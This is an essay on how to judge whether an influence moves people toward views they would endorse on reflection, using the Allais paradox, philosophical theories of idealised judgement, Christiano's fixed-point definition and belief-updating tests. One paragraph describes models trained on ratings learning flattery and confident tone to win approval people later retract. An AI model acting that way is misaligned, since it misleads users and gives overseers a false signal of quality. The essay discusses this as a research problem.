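# How to tell which influences move people toward judgements they would endorse on reflection

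## The question and a first example

An influence is anything outside a person that changes their mind, such as an argument, a fact, the wording of a choice, praise or pressure. Some influences lead people to judgements they would stand by after careful thought, and others lead them to judgements they would reject. To tell these apart, one has to compare what a person says now with their reflective judgement, which is the judgement they would reach after a stated procedure of reflection. The procedure specifies how much time they have, what information they get and which arguments they hear. Economists and philosophers have argued over this comparison for decades, and AI researchers have joined them more recently.

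In May 1952 the American statistician Leonard Savage went to a conference on the theory of risk in Paris to present a set of axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. Maurice Allais, a French economist, thought the axioms demanded too much. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Allais asked Savage during a lunch break to choose between gambles in two hypothetical situations, and that Savage's answers violated one of his own axioms. Savage later reconsidered the gambles, changed one of his two choices and wrote that he had corrected an error, but Allais didn't think the original choices contained one.

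### The gambles and the sure-thing principle

Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, set the prizes in millions of francs. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the later edition of a book from 1954, put them in dollars:

| Situation | Gamble | Prizes and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| 1 | Gamble 2 | $2,500,000 with probability 0.10; $500,000 with probability 0.89; nothing with probability 0.01 |
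| 2 | Gamble 3 | $500,000 with probability 0.11; nothing with probability 0.89 |
| 2 | Gamble 4 | $2,500,000 with probability 0.10; nothing with probability 0.90 |

(The conference proceedings do not mention these gambles. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, reports that Allais worked on the text containing them that summer, and that historians who traced the sequence accept the common view that he had already tried them on Savage.)

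Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as Savage did. He explained that in the first situation a large fortune is certain, and the chance of a very large one does not seem to make up for even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly the same, 11 in 100 against 10 in 100, so the gamble with the bigger prize is more attractive.

The trouble comes from Savage's sure-thing principle, the rule that a choice between two options should not depend on outcomes the options share. Dietrich and colleagues repeat his illustration of the idea behind it, in which a businessman is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy now, without knowing who will win.

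To see how this bears on Allais's gambles, suppose that one ticket drawn from a hundred settles all four of them:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. If shared outcomes should not matter, we can ignore the last column, which makes Gamble 1 identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 identical to Gamble 4. Anyone who takes Gamble 1 should therefore take Gamble 3, and anyone who takes Gamble 4 should take Gamble 2.

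The algebra gives the same result without any tickets. In Savage's theory a consistent chooser acts as if each prize had a number attached, its utility U, and picks the gamble with the higher average utility. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 then means

U(500,000) > 0.10 U(2,500,000) + 0.89 U(500,000) + 0.01 U(0)

and, after subtracting 0.89 U(500,000) from both sides,

0.11 U(500,000) > 0.10 U(2,500,000) + 0.01 U(0).

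Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means

0.10 U(2,500,000) + 0.90 U(0) > 0.11 U(500,000) + 0.89 U(0)

and, after subtracting 0.89 U(0),

0.10 U(2,500,000) + 0.01 U(0) > 0.11 U(500,000),

which is the reverse of what the first preference required. No set of utilities satisfies both. Ordinary caution about money does not rescue the pair either: a cautious person gives the extra two million little weight and takes Gamble 1, but the same utilities then commit them to Gamble 3.

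### Why Savage changed his choice and Allais would not have

Using the ticket table, Savage reasoned that his choice would make no difference in either situation if one of tickets 12 to 100 came up, so he could consider only the first eleven tickets. With those tickets, he was choosing in both situations whether to give up an outright gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000. His purely personal taste, as he called it, was to keep the gift. He therefore still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

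Savage knew that "error" was an odd word for a preference, and he defended it with an everyday example. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the total to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he realises that he has made a mistake. Savage admitted that he still felt the pull of his own original choices. He also accepted that his principle might need correction. He wrote that anyone who, after thorough deliberation, keeps a pair of preferences that conflict with the principle must abandon or modify it. Mongin sees this as the method that moral philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts principles and verdicts on cases until they fit together.

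Allais would not have revised the choices, and Mongin finds two reasons for this in Allais's writings. First, a very prudent person may reasonably give special weight to a guaranteed fortune, and may just as reasonably take more risk when both options are uncertain and there is no sure gain to protect. Second, the value of one chance in a gamble depends on the others. In Gamble 1 the eleven tickets make $500,000 certain, because the remaining eighty-nine also pay it. In Gamble 3 the same eleven tickets are the only ones that pay anything. On this view the last column of the table matters a good deal, and covering it removes something a sensible person may care about. Allais gives another example in the same article, in which a man refuses a gamble that would practically ruin him, and asks who could call such a man irrational, as translated by Clark in *Allais paradox*.

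The ticket table has also drawn an objection. Allais stated only probabilities, and Mongin, following an argument Ole Hagen made in 1972, points out that other tables fit them equally well. If the ten winning tickets of Gamble 4 are moved from 2–11 to 91–100, its chances stay the same, but there is no longer a single column that can be covered to make the two situations identical. The objection is weaker than it first seems, because someone who cares only about prizes and their probabilities has no reason to mind which table Savage draws, and one suitable table is enough to put that person's choices in conflict with the sure-thing principle. But it does show that Savage needed the further assumption that only prizes and their probabilities matter, and that the parallel in his table came partly from how he chose to assign the tickets.

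Dietrich and colleagues look for the error Savage corrected and find none of the usual kinds. Savage had every prize and probability in front of him. His first choice was an immediate reaction, so it contained no slip of reasoning, and nothing suggests that he gave in to a temptation he disapproved of at the time. The comparison he was making changed, however. As Allais worded the second situation, one compares a 0.90 chance of nothing with a 0.89 chance, and the difference looks negligible. In the ticket table, one compares a 0.01 chance of nothing with no chance at all, and the same hundredth looks large. Savage's revised preference rests on his approval of the table as a way of seeing the problem, but he never explained why this comparison was the correct one.

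Allais thought that the axiom's supporters were the ones failing to reflect. "If so many people accept this axiom without giving it much thought," he wrote, in a passage translated in *A Million for Sure*, an account of the paradox, it is because they do not realise all its implications. So each man thought that the other side had stopped thinking too early. Both agreed that judgement after reflection would settle the quarrel, but they disagreed about what that judgement would be. On Mongin's reading, Allais's "rational man" chooses with everything considered and does not change his mind later, even when facing an opponent.

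### Three judgements and the distance between them

Anyone who claims that the ticket table helped Savage is comparing three judgements. The judgement before the influence was the pair he chose at lunch, Gambles 1 and 4. The judgement after it was Gambles 1 and 3. The reflective judgement is the pair he would choose at the end of a stated reflection procedure. He evidently thought this was the same as his revised choice, and it may be. But that is a further claim, because the revision he described came from working through one argument of his own.

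An influence moves a person toward their reflective judgement if it leaves them at a smaller distance from it than they were before, and away from it if the distance grows:

movement = distance(before, reflective) − distance(after, reflective)

A positive number is movement toward the reflective judgement. For Savage's pair of choices, a simple measure of distance is the number of choices that differ. The verdict on the ticket table then depends entirely on which reflective judgement one supposes him to have:

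| Supposed reflective judgement | Distance before | Distance after | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles 1 and 3, as Savage believed | 1 | 0 | toward |
| Gambles 1 and 4, as Allais's prudent man would choose | 0 | 1 | away |
| Gambles 2 and 4, for someone who would give up the gift | 1 | 2 | away |

As the last row shows, Gambles 2 and 4 satisfy the sure-thing principle just as well as Gambles 1 and 3. A person who really would trade the gift for the larger prize, but who chose Gambles 1 and 3 because of the table, would end up consistent but further from their considered view than when they started. Consistency requires changing one of the original choices, but it doesn't determine which one.

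When a question has a numerical answer, an influence can also fail the definition by overshooting. Suppose someone rates a policy at 30 out of 100, an argument raises the rating to 70, and after reflection they would settle on 45. The argument moved them in the right direction but left them 25 points from the rating they would endorse, when they had started 15 points away.

The definition is hard to use, mainly because we can rarely observe the reflective judgement. We can usually observe a later answer, given after somewhat more thought, which is also what experimenters obtained when they put other people in Savage's situation. Correcting people's actual choices for their mistakes works only if a mistake can be identified independently of the answer it produced, and there was no such mistake in Savage's case. Dietrich and colleagues trace this idea of correcting for mistakes through the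 economics of "nudges", where Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want policy to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

The influence may also change the reflective judgement itself. The ticket table persuaded Savage, and he considered the problem in that form from then on. Had he never drawn it, careful thought might have left him with Gambles 1 and 4. Dietrich and colleagues analyse his reasoning using the philosopher John Broome's theory of how reasoning produces new attitudes. They imagine an adviser leading someone with no knowledge of decision theory through the same steps. She reasons her way to preferring Gamble 3 but still has her old preference for Gamble 4. One of the two then fades, though not necessarily the old one, and even if the old one fades, it may return when she sees the gambles in their original wording. If the adviser judges the session by the view she holds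 at the end of it, the session will seem to have helped her whichever preference she kept. The reflection procedure therefore has to be fixed independently of the influence being tested. If that influence is an argument, the procedure has to include the best reply to it.

### Why persuasion and satisfaction prove little

Successful persuasion shows only that a person's judgement moved in the direction the persuader wanted. That change is the same in every row of the table of movements above, yet it helps in one row and harms in the other two. It also matters little that Savage's argument was good by the standards of decision theory, because Allais had a serious argument on the other side. A person who hears only one of them may change their judgement a great deal just because of who spoke.

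Present satisfaction is an unreliable test because the person giving the verdict is already under the influence, though the test does at least consult them. Savage's car buyer, looking at the full price of the car, finds the cost of the radio trifling. If a salesman had arranged the figures that way to get the sale, the buyer might have driven off pleased with both the radio and the salesman. His satisfaction would come from the same comparison that he rejects on thinking it over. Discomfort is just as unreliable as a sign of a bad influence. Savage still felt drawn to Gamble 4 after he had decided against it, and by his own account this did not show that the revision had harmed him.

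Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, took up the question because they need to find out what those values are, and the obvious method is to ask people. But immediate answers are a poor guide. Savage was an expert on the subject and had all the numbers in front of him, yet he still gave an answer that he took back after more thought. Someone rating a chatbot's reply usually has less knowledge and less time. When developers train a model on people's ratings, they reinforce whatever got a high rating, and flattery or a confident tone can get one as well as good advice can. A model trained only on first answers therefore learns to get immediate approval, including approval that people would later take back. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell accordingly define alignment by what people would judge after reflection.

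## Choosing the standard: what counts as a reflective judgement

A definition that appeals to reflection is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of reflection. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of how people should reflect, and the same person can reach different judgements depending on which account they follow.

Suppose Ruth has taught chemistry at one school for twelve years, and a drug company offers her a job at nearly twice her salary. She is inclined to accept. She wants the money, she thinks the new job will leave her evenings free, and she is still angry that the head teacher promoted someone else last month. But she also believes that people should not abandon those who depend on them, and her exam class depends on her.

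### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s as a way of justifying rules of inference. People give up a rule if it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it reflective equilibrium, which Mongin saw in Savage's willingness to revise his principle. Rawls called the judgements people start from "considered judgements". People hold these at every level of generality, not only about particular cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*.

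Ruth would test her principle against other cases. She didn't blame a colleague who left for a better job after giving a term's notice, so the principle seems too strict as she first put it. She might change it to allow leaving if the people who depend on her have time to make other arrangements. She could then take the job if the company will wait until after the exams. But if she felt surer of the principle than of her verdict on the colleague, she might decide she had let him off too lightly. A separate reference article, also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, has the person decide case by case, revising whatever seems to her less likely to be correct.

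Goodman's method stops there, at what Rawls called narrow equilibrium. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the result to a grammar, which describes how someone already speaks. The principles tidy up a person's judgements and extend them to cases where she had no firm view. To reach a wide equilibrium, she must also consider rival moral views and the philosophical arguments for and against them. Ruth would have to listen to someone who thinks that loyalty to an employer is sentimental, and to someone who thinks that teaching is a vocation. Savage would have to consider Allais's defence of prudence as well as the ticket table. Rawls did not assume that anyone ever reaches a wide equilibrium, or that only one is possible.

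### Full information and the ideal adviser

Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and Michael Smith were more concerned with mistakes about what one is choosing. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her school sweetheart but does not know they are incompatible. On a full-information theory, what is good for her depends on what she would want if she knew what each option was like. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two things for a person is the one she prefers, moral considerations aside, when fully acquainted with both.

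Brandt would have Ruth go over the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, and see which of her desires survive. She might learn that the company's staff answer messages until nine at night, or that the head teacher is about to retire. Railton imagines a fully informed version of Ruth who acts as her adviser. His standard is what the adviser would want Ruth to do in Ruth's own position, which may differ from what the adviser would do herself. The adviser could calmly explain to the head teacher why she was leaving, but she knows that the real Ruth would lose her temper, so she would advise a letter. Smith takes a similar view of reasons for action, and he requires the adviser's desires to be coherent as well as informed.

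### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An addict can want the drug and also want the craving not to move him to act. Christine Korsgaard argued that someone who notices a desire can step back and ask whether it gives her a reason to act, and that she answers by considering whether she could act on it and still be the person she takes herself to be, such as a teacher or a friend. Ruth would notice that much of her enthusiasm for the job dates from the day the head teacher passed her over. If she does not want spite to decide the matter, she has to ask how much she would want the job without it.

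It is not obvious, though, why a desire about a desire should take priority. Sobel reports Smith's argument that a theory which bases reasons on desires has no grounds for preferring second-order desires to whichever desire is stronger. If Ruth's parents taught her to be ashamed of wanting money, her wish not to care about the salary may be the one she should drop. Korsgaard can answer that Ruth should examine the shame in the same way as the spite. That seems right, but it leaves open how much examination is enough.

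Ruth could easily get conflicting answers. Her revised principle lets her go in the summer, while the facts about the evenings might make her want to stay. Without her anger, she might have no strong wish either way.

### Christiano's formal version

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition exact enough for a computer to approximate. It starts with a question Q, stored as a file on Ruth's computer. She has a few days to answer it and may do anything she ordinarily could, such as writing programs, running experiments or talking to a friend. She can also put any question she likes to an oracle, J, and get an immediate reply. Christiano writes the answer she gives at the end as

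R[Q; J]

because it depends on both the question and the oracle. If the oracle's answers are poor, a few days of work should improve on them, so R[J], the full set of answers that Ruth would write with J's help, is a better oracle than J. When there is nothing left to improve,

J = R[J], that is, J(Q) = R[Q; J] for every question Q,

and Christiano calls J her considered judgement. (For Rawls, considered judgements are where reflection starts. For Christiano, they are where it ends.)

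Ruth, considering the job offer, might ask the oracle how she would feel about the commute after a year, who would take over her exam class, and what she has forgotten to ask. Each reply is what she would have written if she had spent her few days on that question, with the same oracle to help. Since each reply can draw on further replies, her final answer can rest on far more thought than would fit into a few days.

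Chess shows how this can work. Suppose Ruth is asked whether White can force checkmate within n moves from a given position, counting both players' moves. If n is 0, or the game is already over, she can tell by looking at the board. Otherwise, she lists the legal moves and asks the oracle about each resulting position, with n − 1 moves left. If it is White's turn, White can force checkmate if at least one reply is yes. If it is Black's turn, every reply has to be yes. So if J is right about positions with n − 1 moves left, Ruth is right about positions with n. Since she is right when n is 0, she is right for every n, and she needs to know only the rules of chess. The limit on moves matters because positions can recur. Without it, the answers for two positions could each depend on the other, and a wrong answer would be as consistent as the right one. Christiano warns of such loops.

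A considered judgement of this kind might not exist if the oracle had to give one definite answer to each question. Suppose Ruth answers "Should I leave?" by asking J the same question and writing the opposite of its answer. Her answer never matches J's, so no definite answer satisfies the equation. Christiano therefore lets the oracle answer at random, with fixed probabilities. If J answers yes with probability p, Ruth writes yes with probability 1 − p, and the two probabilities match when p = 1/2.

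For the general case, Christiano appeals to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If a set in a finite-dimensional space is closed, bounded and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), then any continuous map from the set to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Here each point is a list of probabilities, one for every possible answer to every possible question. The list is finite because he limits each file to a gigabyte, and the set is convex because a mixture of two such lists is another such list. The map from J to R[J] is continuous because Ruth can ask only a limited number of questions in a few days, so a slight change in the oracle's probabilities changes the probabilities of her answers only slightly.

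The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but whether it is a good one depends on how Ruth uses the few days. If she is lazy and just copies the oracle's answer, every value of p satisfies the equation, and "leave" and "stay" are equally her considered judgement.

Christiano himself worries that a four-year-old with such an oracle would have no better views on political economy than a four-year-old without one, because the child would not know what to ask. He also worries that an adult might look just as limited to someone wiser. He hopes that adults have crossed a threshold, since they know to ask how they should approach a question and can use the reply. He admits he may be wrong about this, but still expects the considered judgement to be much wiser than the person who started.

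The other worry is an answer that reproduces itself, such as a text that leads anyone who reads it to write out the same text, whatever the question was. An oracle that always replied with this text would satisfy J = R[J]. Christiano thinks this extreme case is unlikely, because people can answer some questions without consulting the oracle. He finds milder versions more plausible, especially if someone searches through every possible argument for the best one, because the search may find one that is persuasive but inaccurate. He would either rely on very close checking, which helps only if it removes errors faster than it introduces them, or allow only questions whose chains of further questions come to an end, as in the chess example.

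Christiano also sketched how a machine could approximate J by predicting what Ruth would write. She would do the work herself on a random 1 per cent of questions, and the machine would learn from the result. But if the training questions were random strings, nearly all of them would be meaningless, and the machine could get 99.999 per cent of them right while failing on every question anyone cared about. He would instead train it on the kinds of question that people ask it while answering other questions.

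### Irving and Askell's definition

Irving and Askell give a less formal definition in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argue that people answer questions about their values badly because of bias, missing knowledge and a limited ability to think things through. Ruth's reflective judgement is the answer she would give "after these limitations have been removed", when someone has pointed out her biases in a way that helps her avoid them and she has all the knowledge in the world and as long as she likes to think. Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, but it is closer to Brandt's and Railton's accounts than to Rawls's, because it improves the thinker's situation and does not mention fitting principles to cases.

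Irving and Askell's version also sets a higher standard than Christiano's. In Christiano's version, Ruth has only the evidence she can gather in a few days, and if that isn't enough, her considered judgement may be to run an experiment. In Irving and Askell's, she already knows the result. Christiano sees little loss in his lower standard, because a machine that didn't know the result would have to run the experiment anyway before it could act on it. Similarly, an AI adviser that doesn't know whether the drug company will close its laboratory next year can't tell Ruth what she would decide if she knew.

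Irving and Askell themselves doubt that their concept is well defined for real people. They cite Robert Sugden, one of the three economists who analysed Savage's revision, against the picture of a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. If there is no such agent inside, removing the errors may not leave one definite set of values. (They propose debate between AI systems as a way of approximating the idealised answer.)

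### Whether full information is possible, and why it should count

Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel all published doubts that anyone could be fully informed in the required sense. Sobel argued that nobody could perfectly forecast all their possible first kisses, because after a few of them the next could no longer feel as it would to someone who had never kissed anyone. The same problem applies to forecasting Ruth's first week outside teaching. An adviser who had already lived through twenty careers would know a great deal about that week but not how it would feel to Ruth.

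The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that a fully informed version of himself would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. That version might want things he could not understand, and he asks why its wishes should count as his. He suggests that few people would decide whether to put down a dog by asking what the dog would want if it knew everything.

David Enoch questioned why a theory should idealise desires at all. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to improve. Enoch argues that the same holds for desires. If Ruth's desires settle what is good for her, her present desires should be enough. If informed desires are better because they are a more reliable guide to her good, then her good doesn't depend on what she desires,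 which contradicts the theory's main claim.

Sobel replies that the idealisation does have an independent fact to capture, but that this fact is about the option. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, you might have them rinse their mouth between tastings and vary the order, so that they taste each flavour properly. You need no prior view about which flavour they ought to like. By the same reasoning, if Ruth wants the job because she mistakenly thinks it will free her evenings, she wants a job that the company is not offering. Enoch rejected this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

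Sobel's reply seems to justify correcting Ruth's information. But more facts about the gambles could not have settled Savage's dispute with Allais. The reply also doesn't show that Ruth should decide calmly or make her desires consistent. And Sobel concedes that this rationale doesn't apply to an idealisation that cannot produce a perfect forecast. A practical test, however, needs only a better forecast than the one Ruth has now.

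### No neutral way to choose a procedure

Carlsmith's main objection, which applies to every account above, is that the judgement you reach may depend on how you reflect. Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Should your reflection include reading it? Afterwards you would say it had opened your eyes, but now you might call it brainwashing. The order of events may matter too. Suppose Ruth hears from a friend who left teaching and is thriving, and from a former pupil who became a chemist because of her. Her final judgement may depend on which of them she hears from first.

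Carlsmith considers choosing the procedure without reference to the person's own attitudes. Full information is the best candidate he finds, but it does not resolve conflicts between values. Ruth could know everything about both jobs and still not know how much her loyalty to the school should weigh against the salary.

We could instead use whatever procedure Ruth favours now. But she may not have a settled view, or her view may change with her mood. She could also be mistaken, for example if she favoured a procedure that ended the inquiry before she heard anything unwelcome. And if the procedure implied that she should give up something she cherished, she might reasonably take that as evidence against the procedure.

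The remaining option is to use the procedure that Ruth would favour after reflecting, but then we have to specify how she reflects. Many procedures, including bad ones, would lead people to approve of them. A person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could well be glad of the brainwashing afterwards. She would meet the condition without having learned anything, like lazy Ruth copying out the oracle's answer. Carlsmith also sees no natural point at which to stop reflecting. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, we can always ask whether a hundred copies would have found a mistake.

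### Agreement across procedures, and questions with no answer

One reply is that the choice of procedure may matter less, because different procedures often agree. Carlsmith allows that very few of his possible idealised selves would want to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, even if they disagreed about much else. Doing so would therefore be a mistake for him, even if no single procedure is decisive.

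This suggests a stricter version of the definition of movement. We can calculate the movement separately for several procedures, and say that an influence helped only if the result is positive for all of them. Suppose that Ruth rates her inclination to leave at 70 out of 100. A former colleague's account of working evenings at the company lowers it to 50, while an appeal to her conscience by the head teacher would have lowered it to 20. Suppose also that three procedures would have led her to the ratings below:

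| Reflection procedure | Rating after reflection | Movement from the colleague's account | Movement from the head teacher's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week alone with both contracts | 55 | +10 | −20 |
| A week of conversations with friends | 40 | +20 | +10 |
| A trial week at the company | 30 | +20 | +30 |

The colleague's account helped Ruth by all three standards. Whether the head teacher's appeal helped depends on which procedure one trusts, so that question remains open. Savage's ticket table would also fail this stricter test, because it moved him toward one of the supposed reflective judgements and away from the other two.

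The rule depends on a good list of procedures. Including three near-copies of one procedure makes agreement easy to get, and including a sufficiently strange procedure can put almost any influence in doubt. Choosing the list is still a value judgement, as Carlsmith would point out. But people who disagree about which procedure is best may agree that a few are reasonable, and then they can at least accept the same verdicts when those few agree.

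When the procedures disagree, the question may have no single answer for that person. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements between people and between cultures to survive any amount of reflection. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they suggest that an AI system should recognise such cases and either choose an action that is reasonable either way or wait while people deliberate further. They admit that waiting is not always possible, as when a driver's brakes fail with an obstacle ahead. Ruth can ask the company for another fortnight, but the offer will eventually lapse.

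Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are best treated as advisers. He mentions a friend who was distressed to think that his idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith argues that the friend is free to reject both that self and the procedure that produced it. On this view, Ruth may have to choose some of her values because there is no existing answer for reflection to reveal. That is plausible for a close choice between two careers, but less so where she is wrong about the hours or the contract, since every reasonable procedure would correct her.

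### Whether people would accept the result

A procedure is of little use as a standard if people reject it whenever it contradicts them. In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked about 1,000 American workers on an online platform eight contested moral questions. About 20 per cent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45 per cent strongly disagreed. More than 80 per cent thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years. Most of those who did not think abortion immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious.

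Participants were more flexible about how society should settle such questions. They rated seven methods of making good social policy: democracy, world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, friends and family, long thought, and debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree. Support rose when they rated the methods again for an imagined society in which everyone is well educated, well meaning and cleverer than the cleverest people alive. It fell when they were told that the method had reached the opposite of their own view, and fell further when the disagreement was about abortion. Even then, the average response was favourable for every method except friends and family.

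Hobbhahn and Landgrebe call this mild evidence. People tend to agree with survey statements, and the sample was not nationally representative. Most participants also expected each method to produce results somewhat closer to their own view, and those with stronger expectations tended to support the method more. These correlations were all below 0.5, so the expectation probably explains only part of the support.

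In a second survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to eliminate the support. Rewording the questions made little difference, but support fell when the people deciding held opposite moral or political views, and when the question reminded participants that people have flaws. Support was much lower when AI systems made the decisions, although the survey described them as just as clever and well meaning as the imagined humans. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, a workshop paper on both surveys, concludes that the main findings are robust in ordinary settings and weaker under adversarial questions. A third survey asked about instructions for powerful AI systems. Participants gave little support to letting the company that built the system decide. The option they generally favoured most was having the AI consider many possible outcomes and choose the best for society.

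All of these questions were about hypothetical policies, so nobody had to live with a result. Accepting a policy is also different from changing one's mind. A voter can accept the outcome of a referendum and still believe the majority was wrong. The surveys therefore give some reason to think people would tolerate decisions from a reflection process they trusted. They don't show that people would adopt its conclusions as their own, which is closer to what Ruth would have to do if an adviser told her what she would think after reflection.

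### What to write down before a test

Since the choice of procedure can decide the verdict, anyone testing an influence should record that choice before seeing what the influence did. For Ruth the record might look like this:

| Choice | Example for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Time | Ten days, with a provisional answer on the fifth and a final one on the tenth |
| Information | Both contracts, the company's real working hours, and a day spent in its laboratory |
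| Company | Mostly alone, with two long conversations: one with a friend who left teaching and one with a friend who stayed |
| Arguments heard | The strongest case for leaving and for staying, each with a reply, in an order decided by a coin |
| Who sets the procedure | Ruth, with help from someone who gains nothing from her decision |

More time is not always better. Ruth could become bored or lonely during a long retreat, and away from her pupils she might lose the sense of urgency that makes their exams matter to her. Company also affects people's judgements, because they like to impress their friends. The record should also specify what will count as having no answer, such as a change of more than 20 points between the fifth and tenth days.

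Ruth should approve the procedure before she hears the argument under test, because afterwards she may prefer whichever procedure supports it. For the same reason, the person making the argument should not choose what else she hears. If the drug company's recruiter picked the friends she talked to and the day she visited the laboratory, her ten days of reflection would be part of the recruitment.

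## What it means to agree now with a later judgement

Once Ruth has written down her ten-day procedure, she can ask how she stands today toward the judgement it will produce. She may already agree with it, even without knowing so, if she thinks now that she should leave in the summer and would still think so on the tenth day. She may instead defer to it. Suppose a friend who has watched many teachers in her position is sure she will decide to stay, and Ruth decides to stay because of that forecast. She then has the conclusion without the reasons, and could only mention the friend if a colleague asked why she was staying. Or she may approve only of the procedure, which commits her to no view about the job. Most of the people Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed approved in this last way.

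Philosophers have worked out the conditions for deference most precisely for beliefs, so we begin with a factual claim that matters to Ruth, that the new job would leave most of her evenings free. We call this claim A.

### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule connecting a person's present confidence in a claim with their future confidence in it. Despite its name, the reflection principle applies to any later opinion, whether or not careful thought produced it:

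P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

P_now(A) is the probability Ruth gives to A today, and the vertical bar means "supposing that". If she supposes that she will later be 90 per cent sure of A, then on that supposition she should be 90 per cent sure of it now.

Usually she won't know what the later figure will be. Suppose it could be any of r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ. By the ordinary rules of probability, her confidence today is an average over these cases:

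P_now(A) = Σ P_now(P_later(A) = rᵢ) × P_now(A | P_later(A) = rᵢ)

The principle lets us replace the last factor with rᵢ:

P_now(A) = Σ P_now(P_later(A) = rᵢ) × rᵢ

The right-hand side is the average of Ruth's possible later credences, or degrees of belief, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. Her credence today must therefore equal the credence she expects to have later.

Suppose Ruth is 60 per cent sure of A and plans to spend a day at the company asking people about their hours. She thinks the visit will leave her at either 90 or 30 per cent, with equal chance. Her expectations are coherent because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is her current confidence. She is certain that her confidence will change by thirty points, but can't say in which direction.

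Now suppose the company's recruiter gives a talk so polished that it would leave her at 80 per cent whatever the real hours were. If she trusted that later figure, she would have to be at 80 already. But the talk would have the same effect whether A was true or false, so knowing that it would leave her at 80 gives her no evidence about her evenings. She should stay at 60 and distrust the later figure. If instead a friend who had read the contract told her that reading it would bring her to 80, she would have good reason to move to 80 straight away, because the contract is evidence about the hours.

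### What predictability can and cannot show

This gives a simple test. Before someone hears an argument, we can ask what view they expect to hold afterwards, on average. If it differs from their present view, they should either adopt it now or discount the later view. The test doesn't require knowing whether A is true, which makes it attractive for questions where the truth is slow to emerge.

The prediction must be the person's own, though. Someone who has read the contract can predict how an honest reading will change Ruth's mind, and a chemistry teacher can predict what her pupils will believe by the end of term, but neither prediction counts against the influence. This also means the test detects only what the person can foresee. If Ruth doesn't know how polished the talk is, she has no reason to expect it to leave her at 80, and a persuader who wants to win will prefer her not to know.

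An influence can pass this test even if it is worthless. Suppose the recruiter tosses a coin to decide whether to give a glowing talk, which leaves Ruth at 90 per cent, or a gloomy one, which leaves her at 30. Her expected later credence is 60 per cent, the same as for the visit, but she learns nothing about the hours from either talk.

A record of someone's beliefs over time allows a further check. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a person's beliefs move with how much certainty the person gains. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the person currently gives to a claim being true, so it is 0.25 at 50 per cent and zero when the person is certain either way. For a Bayesian, who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, movement and the reduction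 in uncertainty must be equal on average.

To see why, let p be the belief now and q the belief after the next piece of information. The difference between movement and uncertainty reduction is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A Bayesian's expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone watching two coin tosses to see whether both will be heads. Her belief starts at 25 per cent, where uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, her belief falls to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, her belief rises to 50 per cent and then goes to 100 per cent or zero, for a total movement of 5/16. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty.

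For Ruth, the visit produces movement of 0.09 and reduces her uncertainty by the same amount on average, from 0.24 to 0.15. The talk that always leaves her at 80% produces movement of 0.04 but reduces her uncertainty by 0.08, so she has become surer than the movement warrants. The coin-tossing recruiter's two talks still pass, because they produce the same figures as the visit. They fail only if the record continues until Ruth learns her real hours. Her total movement would then average 0.42, against the 0.24 of uncertainty she started with, because she would so often have to retreat from a belief she had no grounds for.

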